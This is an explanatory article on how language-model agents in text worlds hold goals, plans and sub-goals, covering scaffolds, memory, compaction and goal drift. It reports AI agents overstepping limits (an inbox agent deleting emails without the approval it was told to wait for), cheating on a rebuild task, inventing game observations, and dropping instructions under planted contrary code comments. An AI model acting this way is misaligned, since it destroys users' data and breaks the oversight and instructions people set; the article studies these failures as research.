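# Goals, plans and intentions in language-model agents tested in text-based worlds

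## What is a language-model agent in a text world, and what is it asked to do?

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose actions. A text world is a simulated environment whose rooms, objects and events are described in words, and the agent acts in it by typing commands such as "take key" or "go north". Researchers give the agent an objective and let it issue commands until it succeeds or runs out of turns. They then study the record to learn how the agent keeps to the objective over many steps, breaks it into smaller ones, and responds when a step fails. Some also look inside the model for traces of the goal, and philosophers disagree about whether any of this amounts to an intention. Fetching a key to get through a locked door is a task in several of these worlds, and it involves most of these issues.

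### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this to generate longer text. Developers train the network on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and, in many recent models, to write out reasoning before it answers. On its own, the model only produces text.

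Researchers turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model its instructions and goal, passes it the world's output, and sends its commands to the world. Some scaffolds also keep memory files or maps, or offer the model tools. The agent runs in a loop in which the model receives an observation, writes some reasoning text, and gives an action. The action may or may not change the world, and the result it returns is the model's next observation.

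Many agents still use the version of this loop set out in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the history of observations $o$ and actions $a$. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each next action given that history. *ReAct* also lets the model write a "thought" wherever it might help. A thought such as "I should get the key" enters the context, so later text can build on it, but it is never sent to the world, so it changes nothing there and produces no observation. Thoughts can still affect what the agent does next. In one household game, an agent without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a basin that did not contain one.

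The basic setup has changed little. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) prompts a model in a household game to think, take an action from a list, observe the result and repeat. The scaffold appends each new message to the history and stops the run after 25 steps.

The text world is supposed to write the observations, but a language model can continue any text, including the world's side of the exchange. The prompt in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) therefore includes the rule "You can't make Observation by yourself". Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with several recent Claude models in *TALES*, a suite of 122 text-game tasks. Instead of stopping after one command, the models often went on to write an imaginary game with invented replies and endings, so the history of a run can record a key that the agent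 never picked up. The models later treated these inventions as fact. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.8, 478 of 1,100 responses were of this kind, and on matched games the average peak score was 5.3%, against 38.9% when the model submitted its commands through a dedicated tool.

### The key and the door

Take a world with three rooms. The agent starts in the hall. The kitchen lies to the east, and the study lies to the north behind a locked door. The key is on the kitchen table. The scaffold gives the agent the goal "Get into the study", and one invented run goes like this:

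| Step | Observation | Reasoning text | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You are in the hall. There is a door to the north and a kitchen to the east. | The study may be behind the door. | go north |
| 2 | The door is locked. | I need a key. I'll try the kitchen. | go east |
| 3 | You are in the kitchen. There is a key on the table. | This may fit the door. | take key |
| 4 | You take the key. | Back to the hall. | go west |
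| 5 | You are in the hall. The door to the north is locked. | I have the key now. | unlock door |
| 6 | The door swings open. | The way is clear. | go north |
| End | You are in the study. | | |

The full record of observations and actions in a run is its *trajectory*. The world that the text describes is always in some *state*, which here consists of where the agent is, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, but only seven can occur, because the door opens only with the key, the study lies behind the door, and this world has no commands for dropping the key or relocking the door.

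| Agent's position | Key held? | Door open? | Best action | Actions left to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hall | no | no | go east | 5 |
| kitchen | no | no | take key | 4 |
| kitchen | yes | no | go west | 3 |
| hall | yes | no | unlock door | 2 |
| kitchen | yes | yes | go west | 2 |
| hall | yes | yes | go north | 1 |
| study | yes | yes | none | 0 |

The *goal state* is the condition that counts as success, which here is the agent being in the study. A *sub-goal* is a condition the agent aims to reach on the way, such as holding the key. Holding the key is also an *instrumental goal*, since it matters only because it opens the door. A *plan* is an ordered set of sub-goals or actions meant to reach the goal state, such as getting the key, returning, unlocking the door and going through. The agent may write out its plan, as it partly does at step 2, or the plan may exist only in the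 network's internal activity. Step 2 also involves some *replanning*, because the agent changes course when it finds the door locked.

The "best action" column is an *optimal policy*, a rule that gives a best action for every state. It covers more situations than a plan does, including one the run above never reached, in which the agent is in the kitchen with the door already open. Researchers use the optimal policy as a standard for judging an agent's actions. In this run, the agent took six actions when five would have been enough.

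Whether that criticism is fair depends on what the agent could see. An agent with *full observability* sees the whole world at each step, while one with *partial observability* sees only what is near it. The agent in the run above saw one room at a time, so it couldn't have known that the door was locked or where the key was, and trying the door was a reasonable way to find out. *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) allows for this in a household game. It separates "pragmatic" actions, which work directly towards the goal, from "epistemic" ones, which only improve the player's knowledge of the situation, and counts how many new facts about the world each action uncovers.

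Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, chose full observability instead. An agent that sees everything does not need to explore or remember what is out of view, and standard search algorithms can compute the optimal policy. The researchers had first tried a grid covered in fog, with a view of three cells around the agent. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model when they tested it, retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. They could not tell whether such mistakes came from a lack of skill or a lack of direction towards the goal.

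### Four kinds of text world

The oldest text worlds are works of interactive fiction, games that people wrote for other people to play. *Zork*, which Infocom published in 1980, opens in a field west of a white house with a boarded front door and a small mailbox. The player types a command, and the game's parser interprets it and accepts or rejects it. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 Infocom games, some of which take human players more than 30 hours. These games offer long, varied puzzles that no AI researcher designed, but researchers have less control because the original writer chose the map, the puzzles and the accepted verbs. Many of the games also award points for exploring, which makes the score an unreliable measure of progress, so *TextQuests* marks the essential puzzles as checkpoints and measures progress by those. Agents may also already know how to solve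 a famous game. Cui and colleagues report that on its first step in *Zork*, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning summary, "I know the classic walkthrough".

Generated games give the experimenter much more control. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, built a program that creates rooms, objects and quests to order. It stores each state as a list of facts, such as that the apple is in the fridge and the fridge is in the kitchen, and each action removes some facts and adds others. The player wins by reaching any state in which a chosen set of facts holds. The program can also build a quest backwards from its end. For a quest that ends with eating an apple, it starts with the apple in the player's hands, then creates a fridge, puts the apple inside and shuts the door. The player begins from that state. The experimenter sets the number of rooms, the length of the quest and the richness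 of the wording, and can remove partial observability by having the game state what a closed chest contains. These games are more predictable than human-written ones, because their English comes from templates and their puzzles follow simple patterns, such as a red key opening a red chest.

Household worlds draw on everyday knowledge. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) has text versions of chores from a simulator for household robots, such as heating something and putting it in its place. Each episode opens with a list of the furniture in the room and an instruction, such as "put a pillow in armchair" (*Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments*, 2026). The text version leaves out most of the physical work. A single "goto" command replaces a whole series of steps and turns, which a route planner works out in the robot version. A failed command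 returns only "Nothing happens", so an agent at a locked door would have to guess what was wrong. The chores are short. The twelve that Cui and colleagues selected take about six steps on average if one knows the solution, compared with 87 for the 54 human-written games in the same suite.

Grids strip away nearly everything except position. MiniGrid, a library of small grid puzzles, includes one whose mission is to "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal", as the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page states. In its original form the puzzle gives the agent a 7 × 7 view encoded as numbers, so researchers have to turn it into text before a language model can play. One way is to describe it. Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, on a collection of game tests for language models, quotes the line "You see a key 1 step to the right and 2 steps forward" from a related grid world. Arghal and colleagues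 print the whole grid as characters. In their notation a tiny key-and-door puzzle might look like this, with A for the agent, K for the key, D for the door, G for the goal and hash signs for walls:

```
# # # # #
# A _ K #
# # D # #
# _ _ G #
# # # # #
```

Their agent has only four actions: up, down, left and right. It picks up the key by stepping onto it, and the door opens when the agent stands next to it with the key. There is no "take key" command, so the sub-goal of getting the key shows only in the agent's route. A grid involves much less language than a text world and needs much less common sense about what things are for, but it lets the experimenter control the size of the grid and the density of its walls, and know exactly how long the shortest route is.

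### Why researchers use them

All these worlds are far simpler than a real house or office, which is much of their appeal. In the generated and simulated ones, the experimenter wrote the rules or can read them, so a program can check whether the agent succeeded. Jordan and colleagues' program compares the stored facts with the goal states at the end of the run, so an agent that puts a book on the right shelf and then takes it away gets no credit. MiniGrid also rewards speed: a success scores 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and a failure scores 0. An agent that succeeds in a tenth of the allowed steps therefore scores 0.91.

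The experimenter can also change one thing and run the task again, a clean comparison that a real office rarely allows. In the small grid above, the shortest route takes six moves. If the experimenter replaces the door with open floor, it takes four, and stepping onto the key becomes a detour. Arghal and colleagues ran this kind of test, leaving a useless key in the grid to see whether the agent would still go to it. In the three-room world, the experimenter could move the key from the kitchen to the hall.

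An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model, so the scaffold can spoil a test of the model. Cui and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-8B the same TextWorld games with different prompts. It scored 18% with a bare prompt and 39% with a list of the currently valid commands at each step. In the key-and-door world, "unlock door" would appear on such a list just when the agent returned to the hall with the key, which would give away a good part of the plan. Phan and colleagues exclude outside tools so that the result reflects the model as far as possible.

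### Given a goal, representing it, having it

People often write that an agent in these experiments "has the goal" of reaching the study. That phrase can express three different claims, and evidence for one is not enough to establish the others.

The prompt shows whether the agent was given a goal. Sometimes it wasn't, even in a world with a well-defined winning state. TextWorld can spell out every action of a quest, state only the last one, or leave the player to work out what the quest is. The wording of a goal also affects whether the agent is given sub-goals. MiniGrid's mission mentions the key and the door, so it includes the sub-goals. If an agent told only to "get into the study" fetches the key, it has worked out that sub-goal for itself.

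*Does the agent represent the goal?* It does if the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes the text, carry information about what counts as success or where the goal lies. Stating the goal in the prompt doesn't guarantee this, since the network might make little use of that sentence. Researchers look for the information with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read, say, the goal's location from the activations. Finding it wouldn't show that the agent has the goal. A model that reads a story about a burglar hunting for a key may well represent the burglar's goal without having that goal itself.

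*Does the agent have the goal?* This depends on whether the goal guides what the agent does. We would expect an agent with the goal to look elsewhere if the key were missing from the kitchen, and to ignore the key if the door were already open. Philosophers dispute whether that would be enough for an intention. Behaviour alone can also be misleading. As Arghal and colleagues point out, an agent may fail because it lacks the ability, or because it acts sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid. It may also succeed for the wrong reason. An agent that had memorised "go east, take key, go west, unlock door, go north" would reach the study in five moves, as the optimal policy prescribes, but it would type the same five commands even if someone had moved the key to the hall.

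## Where does the agent keep its goal?

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, do not change during a run, so the goal has to reach the model again as text every time it chooses an action. The scaffold puts that text together, and it can draw on five places. For the agent that must get into the locked study, they might look like this:

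| Place | What it might contain | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Your goal is to get into the study." | At every step |
| Running history | "The door is locked." "I need a key." | At every step, until the scaffold shortens the history |
| Task list | "Find the key (done). Take it to the door (open)." | When the scaffold prints the list or the model calls it up |
| Notes file | "The study key was on the kitchen table." | When the scaffold loads the file or the model opens it |
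| Memory store | Hundreds of dated sentences about the house | Only the few that a search returns |

A goal can drop out of this text. It can also stay in the text and stop guiding the agent.

### Prompts, histories and summaries

The *system prompt* is a block of instructions that the scaffold puts at the start of each call, so a goal placed there is repeated word for word at every step. The running history follows it. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on managing long histories, treats this history as the agent's working state, including unresolved sub-goals. In the three-room world, the need for a key appears only in the history. If the scaffold deleted the first few steps, the agent would have to try the door again to learn that it was locked.

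Six steps fit easily into a model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once. An agent that works for hours can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens, and its accuracy drops well before the window is full. *Slipstream* cites losses of 13.9% to 85% as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there. Most scaffolds therefore use *compaction*, in which a model summarizes the history and the scaffold replaces the history with the summary.

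What an agent retains when its context is summarized depends on the design. *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt and the latest action and observation, and replaces the rest with a "handoff summary", so the agent can lose what it has learned but not its goal. In the experiments in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the summary also replaced the opening message, so an instruction survived only if the model wrote it into the summary.

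One task was to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent could run but not read. The opening message contained three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The losses grew because each summary drew on the one before, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51.

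The agents retained their goal much better than their rules. They could reopen the half-built program on disk and see what they were making, but no file recorded what they must not do. Summaries of 44 real coding sessions similarly left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Losing the rules does not explain why some agents cheated, though, because the cheating began before the first summary.

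In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval, but it began deleting them. In a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Yue wrote that her large inbox had "triggered compaction" and that the agent "lost my original instruction". *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in 100 sessions with the model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards, when sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary produced by compaction had omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30. When the researchers restated the instruction straight after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the problem, but not the deletions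 in those 13 sessions, where the instruction had been restated.

### Task lists and notes files

A task list stores sub-goals so that the scaffold can show them to the model again. In *Uni-LaViRA* (2026), a system for agents that follow written directions to navigate, the model receives the list at every step and must update it before choosing an action. Without the list, the agent loses track of which sub-goals it has completed and often stops at the first matching landmark. An agent in the three-room world might similarly stop once it had the key.

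*AdMem* (2026) leaves more to the model by giving it tools to manage its own list of goals. One tool records the goal and a step-by-step plan. Another adds a sub-goal whose success the agent should be able to observe. "Hold the key" would qualify, since the game reports "You take the key." A third tool closes the sub-goal with a verdict and a short justification.

An agent can lose its goal if it keeps only a list of subtasks. If the list included "get the key" but never mentioned the study, the agent would have nothing left to do once it had the key. *OneDayAgent* (2026) guards against this by giving the model one subtask at a time while keeping the user's original request as the aim that every subtask must serve.

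To-do lists can also end up containing goals that nobody set. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) studied compaction summaries that include a section for open to-dos. They estimate that up to 67.7% of these to-dos had no basis in the previous summary or in anything the environment had returned. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles that the friend had asked for. The summarising model recorded this as a to-do to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, that action carried out a particular entry in a summary, even though the scaffold had kept the user's request in the context word for word throughout.

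A notes file is stored outside the context window, so it remains however many times the context is summarized, but it has no effect until its text reaches the model. Some scaffolds load the file automatically. For example, OpenCode, a program for running coding agents, copies a file named AGENTS.md into the system prompt. In other designs, the model has to open the file itself. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to disk before each summarization and put the file's location in the summary, but the agents did no better than with the summary alone.

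Old notes can also give the agent goals that the user no longer wants. After the inbox incident, someone suggested to Yue that standing instructions to be proactive might have caused it. Yue had already gone through the agent's notes files to delete such lines but conceded, "Maybe I missed something," according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

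### A searchable memory: the agents of Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known memory store for language-model agents. It ran 25 characters for two game days in a small town called Smallville. The town looked like the video game The Sims on screen, but the model behind the characters, GPT-3.5-turbo, received it as text ("there is a stove in the kitchen") and replied with actions in words. Each character began as a paragraph of description, which the scaffold split into the character's first memories. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, started with the intent to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. The researchers did not script the invitations or the preparations.

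**Observing.** The scaffold writes down everything a character perceives or does in a *memory stream*, a growing list of dated sentences. The stream soon becomes too long to send to the model, so the scaffold searches it and scores each memory:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

The scaffold multiplies recency by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved the memory. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is new; it gave tidying a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The scaffold rescales each score to between 0 and 1, adds the three together, and sends the model the highest-scoring memories that fit in its context window.

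Suppose the key-and-door agent had such a store, with room for only two memories in the prompt. It is standing at the locked door, and the scores (invented here) are:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The neighbour said the house is for sale." | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| "There is a key on the kitchen table." | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| "You want to get into the study." | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
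| "A cat is asleep on the rug." | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The prompt would mention the key but not the reason to fetch it. The goal would still be in the store, but it would have no effect on this step. Smallville reduces this risk by including a paragraph about the character's overall goals and disposition in many of its prompts.

The model reflects when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a game day. It receives the latest 100 memories and proposes three questions about them. The scaffold retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model draws conclusions from them, for example that the student Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research. These conclusions also go into the stream, where later reflections can build on them.

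The model first writes a plan for the whole day in five to eight parts, because when the researchers asked it only what Klaus should do at a given moment, he had lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. For example, the plan for Eddy Lin, a music student, included working on a composition from 1:00 to 5:00 p.m. The model then divides each part into hours, and each hour into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy plans to have a snack at 4:00, take a short walk at 4:05 and tidy his workspace at 4:50. The plan is stored in the memory stream, so a search can return it alongside observations and reflections. At every step the model decides whether to continue with the plan or react to something new. If it reacts, it rewrites the plan from that moment on.

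By the end of the second day, twelve other characters had heard about Isabella's party, and five came. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments. The other four said in interviews that they were interested, but they had made no plan to come that day. In another retrieval failure, Tom Moreno could recall that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but not whether there was a party. Other characters made many suggestions to Isabella, including a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely refused. Her own interests shifted as a result, and she later described herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training to follow instructions made the characters too agreeable.

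In a test of the design, 100 people ranked characters' interview answers by how believable they were. The full system scored 29.89. It scored 26.88 without reflections, 25.64 without reflections or plans, and 21.21 without any stored memories. The memory store clearly helped the characters talk like people with a past and a schedule. The ratings are weaker evidence that the characters pursued goals, since a character could give a believable answer about the party and still not turn up.

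### Goal drift

In other experiments, the goal stays in the system prompt throughout, but the agent still moves away from it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) calls this *goal drift*. The agent managed a portfolio in a simulated stock market. Its system prompt gave it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and each available stock served one goal or the other. Emails from stakeholders and news about rival funds then pushed the agent towards the other goal, but it was never told to switch.

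The main score compares the agent under pressure with the same agent left in peace. If $\phi_b$ is the share of available money that the undisturbed agent puts into the right stocks, and $\phi_e$ the share under pressure, then

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

An agent that falls from 80% to 60% has a drift score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, with 20 random seeds for each condition. With a plain prompt, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Adding sentences such as "your one and only goal is to maximize profits" nearly eliminated the drift.

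In a harder test with the same structure as the key and the door, the agent had to make money first as a means of cutting emissions, then switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. An agent that kept pursuing profit after that had drifted from its goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest condition it left a few old stocks unsold. All the models were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

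One possible cause of the drift is that the system prompt is too far back in the text. To check, the researchers replaced the money-making phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and drift mostly fell well below its earlier level. Then they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour. But an agent that copies random strings cannot trade, which counts as drift, so this test is better evidence of copying than of a change of goal. Most of the correlations were also not statistically significant.

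*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models hardly drifted over 30 steps. Each model then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted for 30 steps, with that agent's history in the context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned reliably to the goal in the system prompt. In a simulated emergency room most models recovered, so the effect depends on the environment.

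In another test, the researchers changed the stored goal. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers edited the system prompt to name emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on switched to the new goal.

Whether an agent keeps its goal also depends on what the goal is. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put an instruction in AGENTS.md, gave the agent twelve coding tasks in a row, and planted code comments with arguments against the instruction. When the instruction favoured speed over repeated security checks, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in every run. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model largely obeyed. Saebo and colleagues conclude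 that drift is more likely when an instruction conflicts with values the model acquired in training. They tested only a few pairs of values, in small and somewhat contrived code bases.

### Can a stored sentence work as a desire?

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that the best candidate for a desire in a Smallville agent is a sentence in its memory stream of the form "You desire that P". In their view, the sentence qualifies because the program feeds it into planning together with relevant observations, and the agent then acts in ways that would tend to bring P about. Their example is the party. They write that the agent met and invited every resident, which overstates the result, but without the stored sentence about the party it would still be hard to explain why twelve characters had heard about it and the café was decorated. Whether the sentence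 is a real desire depends on one's theory of desire, but the narrower claim about storage is only that the scaffold gives the sentence its role.

The English meaning of a stored sentence cannot be what makes it the agent's goal. Suppose a programmer changes BabyAGI, an early agent built around a list of tasks, so that it stores the opposite of each task and reverses it again when reading the list. The model adds "get the key", the file contains "do not get the key", and at the next step the model receives "get the key". The agent behaves exactly as before, yet anyone who opened the file would conclude that it was avoiding the key.

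A defender of the claim can accept this, because the claim requires only a rule, recoverable from the program, for translating the stored text into what it does. Here the rule is negation, so "do not get the key" stands for the goal of getting the key. This reply seems right, but it means that nobody can read an agent's goals from its files without knowing how the surrounding code uses them.

But the reply depends on the model acting on the right text once it receives it, and the drift experiments show that this can fail. OpenCode included the instruction about speed at every step, yet GPT-5 mini eventually stopped following it, which no one could have predicted from OpenCode's code. The reversal could also happen inside the model. Suppose the programmer left BabyAGI alone and added a line to the prompt: "Treat every task on the list as its opposite." The model might follow this for nine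 tasks and then do the tenth as written. The only way to find out a sentence's role is to change it and see whether the agent's actions change, as Menon and colleagues did with the system prompt.

### What belongs to the scaffold and what to the model

Two comparisons help separate the scaffold's role from the model's. Wang and colleagues changed the storage but kept the models the same. Ordinary compaction preserved on average only 17% of the side instructions they had planted in long conversations. When a separate component extracted those instructions and attached them to the summary, more than 90% survived. In the takeover test, Menon and colleagues gave different models the same history and system prompt, and only some recovered the goal. The scaffold controls which text reaches the model and when, but how much weight each sentence gets depends on the model.

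The division between model and scaffold is blurry because the model writes much of what the scaffold stores, including the summaries and plans. In Smallville, it also rates the importance of each memory. A goal disappears in compaction when the model leaves it out of the summary and the scaffold then deletes the history.

To diagnose a single mistake, such as the agent walking away from the study door with the key in its hand, researchers can start with the exact text of the last call to the model. If the goal is missing from that text, the storage failed. If the goal is there, the fault lies in how the model used it, but the text alone cannot show whether the network represented the goal at all. Researchers look for that in the activations, as *Goal-Drift Probes* did with an agent in the household game ALFWorld.

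## How does the agent turn one goal into sub-goals?

The goal "get into the study" takes more than one command from where the agent starts, so the agent has to find conditions that it can bring about now and that lead to the goal. A systematic way to find them is to work backwards from the goal.

### Working backwards from the study

To enter the study, the agent must be in the hall and the door must be open. To open the door, it must be in the hall and have the key. To get the key, it must first reach the kitchen table. It can walk to the kitchen from where it is standing, so the chain ends there.

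Planning programs older than language models do this with a simple rule. Each action $a$ has preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$, facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$, and facts it makes false, $\text{del}(a)$. If $G$ is the set of facts wanted after the action, the facts wanted before it are

$$G' = (G \setminus \text{add}(a)) \cup \text{pre}(a),$$

provided that the action adds something in $G$ and deletes nothing in it. In the three-room world, the rule gives:

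| Wanted | Action that brings it about | Wanted before that action |
|---|---|---|
| in the study | go north | in the hall, door open |
| in the hall, door open | unlock door | in the hall, key held |
| in the hall, key held | go west | in the kitchen, key held |
| in the kitchen, key held | take key | in the kitchen, key on the table |
| in the kitchen, key on the table | go east | in the hall, key on the table |

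The last entry describes the starting state. The middle column, read from bottom to top, lists the optimal policy's five-action plan. The plan includes the walk back to the hall, which a looser list such as "get the key, open the door, go in" leaves out.

The rule only works with facts the agent has. An agent that sees one room at a time doesn't know where the key is, so its chain stops at "key held" and it needs a different kind of sub-goal, which is to find out where the key is. It must also know that keys open doors. When a model writes "I need a key" at a locked door, it may have worked back from the door or may be repeating a very common association between doors and keys, and in most games both would produce the same sentence.

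Working backwards saves effort when there are few ways into the goal. If the hall led to ten other rooms, an agent planning forwards would have to consider ten first moves, while an agent planning backwards would still find one door and one key. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, call such a narrow passage a bottleneck. They gave GPT-4o planning puzzles and counted how many steps a standard search algorithm needed in each direction. The model did better in the direction that needed less search, but it was worse overall at writing plans backwards. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks, it solved 39.5% of problems forwards and 20.5% backwards. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model is worse at planning backwards because it generates text from left to right and because of its training data.

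To fix this, they had the model swap the start and the goal, plan forwards, and then reverse the result. Mixing these plans with ordinary ones raised the Blocksworld score to 48.5%. This method works only if every action can be undone, which isn't true of the three-room world, where the agent cannot relock the door. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may have narrowed. The backward chain describes the logic of the task, and a model may fetch the key without having followed it.

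### Three ways to get sub-goals from a model

A developer can ask for all the sub-goals before the first action, let them appear as the agent acts, or ask for them only when the agent gets stuck.

An agent that plans before acting writes its full list of actions from the request alone. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) write this as $\mathcal{P} \sim \pi(q)$ in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, where $q$ is the request and $\mathcal{P} = (a_1, \dots, a_T)$ is the full sequence of actions. The scaffold then has the agent carry out the list. In the three-room world, the agent would have to write the list before trying the door or seeing the kitchen, so it might leave out the key or plan to look for it in the wrong room.

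ReAct interleaves reasoning with action and has no separate planning stage, so any sub-goal the model writes down is another thought, such as "I need a key". The scaffold doesn't record it as a sub-goal or check whether the agent has achieved it, so it works as a sub-goal only if later commands follow from it.

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of splitting a step only when it fails. The scaffold first gives the whole task to an "executor", a model that acts in a ReAct loop and ends by writing "task completed" or "task failed". If it fails, a "planner" model splits the task into a few steps, typically three to five, and joins them with AND or OR. Each step then goes through the same procedure, up to a fixed depth.

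Applied to the key and the door, it might go like this:

1. The executor receives "get into the study", finds the door locked, and writes "task failed".
2. The planner writes "find the key AND unlock the door AND enter the study".
3. The executor receives "find the key", searches the hall, and fails again.
4. The planner writes "look in the kitchen OR look in the cellar".
5. The executor finds the key in the kitchen, so the scaffold skips the cellar and moves on to the door.

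A better executor would have fetched the key at step 1, and the planner would not have written any sub-goals. The sub-goals therefore depend on both the task and what the executor cannot do alone. The method also relies on the executor to recognise its own failures. Prasad and colleagues found that its judgements of whether it had succeeded closely matched the games' scores.

### How the three methods compare

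Prasad and colleagues tested all three with GPT-3.5. On 134 household games in ALFWorld, ReAct and a full plan tied, while ADaPT did much better. Part of ADaPT's advantage could come from having more attempts, so they also let ReAct try each game three times and kept the best run. That raised ReAct's score only from 43.3% to 47.8%. They also built TextCraft, a test based on Minecraft recipes. Making a beehive takes planks and honeycomb, which the agent may also have to make, so the task divides naturally into sub-goals.

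ADaPT did less well in a later test. *RECAP*, a 2025 planning paper that shares its name with the summarising method described earlier, compared the methods using GPT-4o in a cooking game called Robotouille. In the game's harder version, some actions take time, so it helps to do something else while food cooks. The "full plan" in this comparison was a complete sequence of actions that the model wrote at the start and could not revise.

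| Test | Model | Full plan first | ReAct | ADaPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-3.5 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 71.6% |
| TextCraft | GPT-3.5 | 27% | 19% | 52% |
| Robotouille, instant actions | GPT-4o | 12% | 38% | 40% |
| Robotouille, delayed actions | GPT-4o | 2% | 24% | 14% |

The paper's own method scored 70% and 53% on the two cooking tests. It writes a full list of sub-tasks, carries out only the first, and then revises the rest. It also keeps all levels of the plan in one context, whereas ADaPT runs each sub-task in a separate context that may lack information from the others. This could plausibly explain ADaPT's low scores, but the researchers were promoting a rival method and had to write their own version of ADaPT for the game.

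Their tests also show that an agent may need more than three levels of sub-tasks. On one cheeseburger recipe, their method succeeded in 80% of runs, but this fell to 10% when they limited it to three levels and to zero with two. Under these limits, the agent had to act on sub-tasks that were still too broad to carry out directly.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of having a plan from the effect of following it. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ReAct solved 44% of the ALFWorld games, and giving it a written plan raised this only to 48%. A scaffold that took the agent through a fixed plan item by item reached 56%, and one that revised the remaining plan after each step reached 63%. The score rose to 84% when the scaffold split the task into sub-goals and gave each to a separate worker. The methods ranked in the same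 order with two other models. The sub-goal scaffold made the split in advance, so this result doesn't test ADaPT's idea of waiting for a failure before splitting the task. Another scaffold reached 92% by carrying out several complete plans and choosing the best result, which gave it more attempts than the others.

The written plan helped ReAct so little partly because the agent often didn't follow it. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every planned step in order, allowing other actions in between. The agent did so in 22% to 27% of the ALFWorld runs, depending on the model. For DeepSeek's model, the share fell from 37% for plans of four or five steps to 21% for six or seven and zero for eight to ten. These figures are rough, because the program agreed only weakly with two human annotators, who agreed no better with each other.

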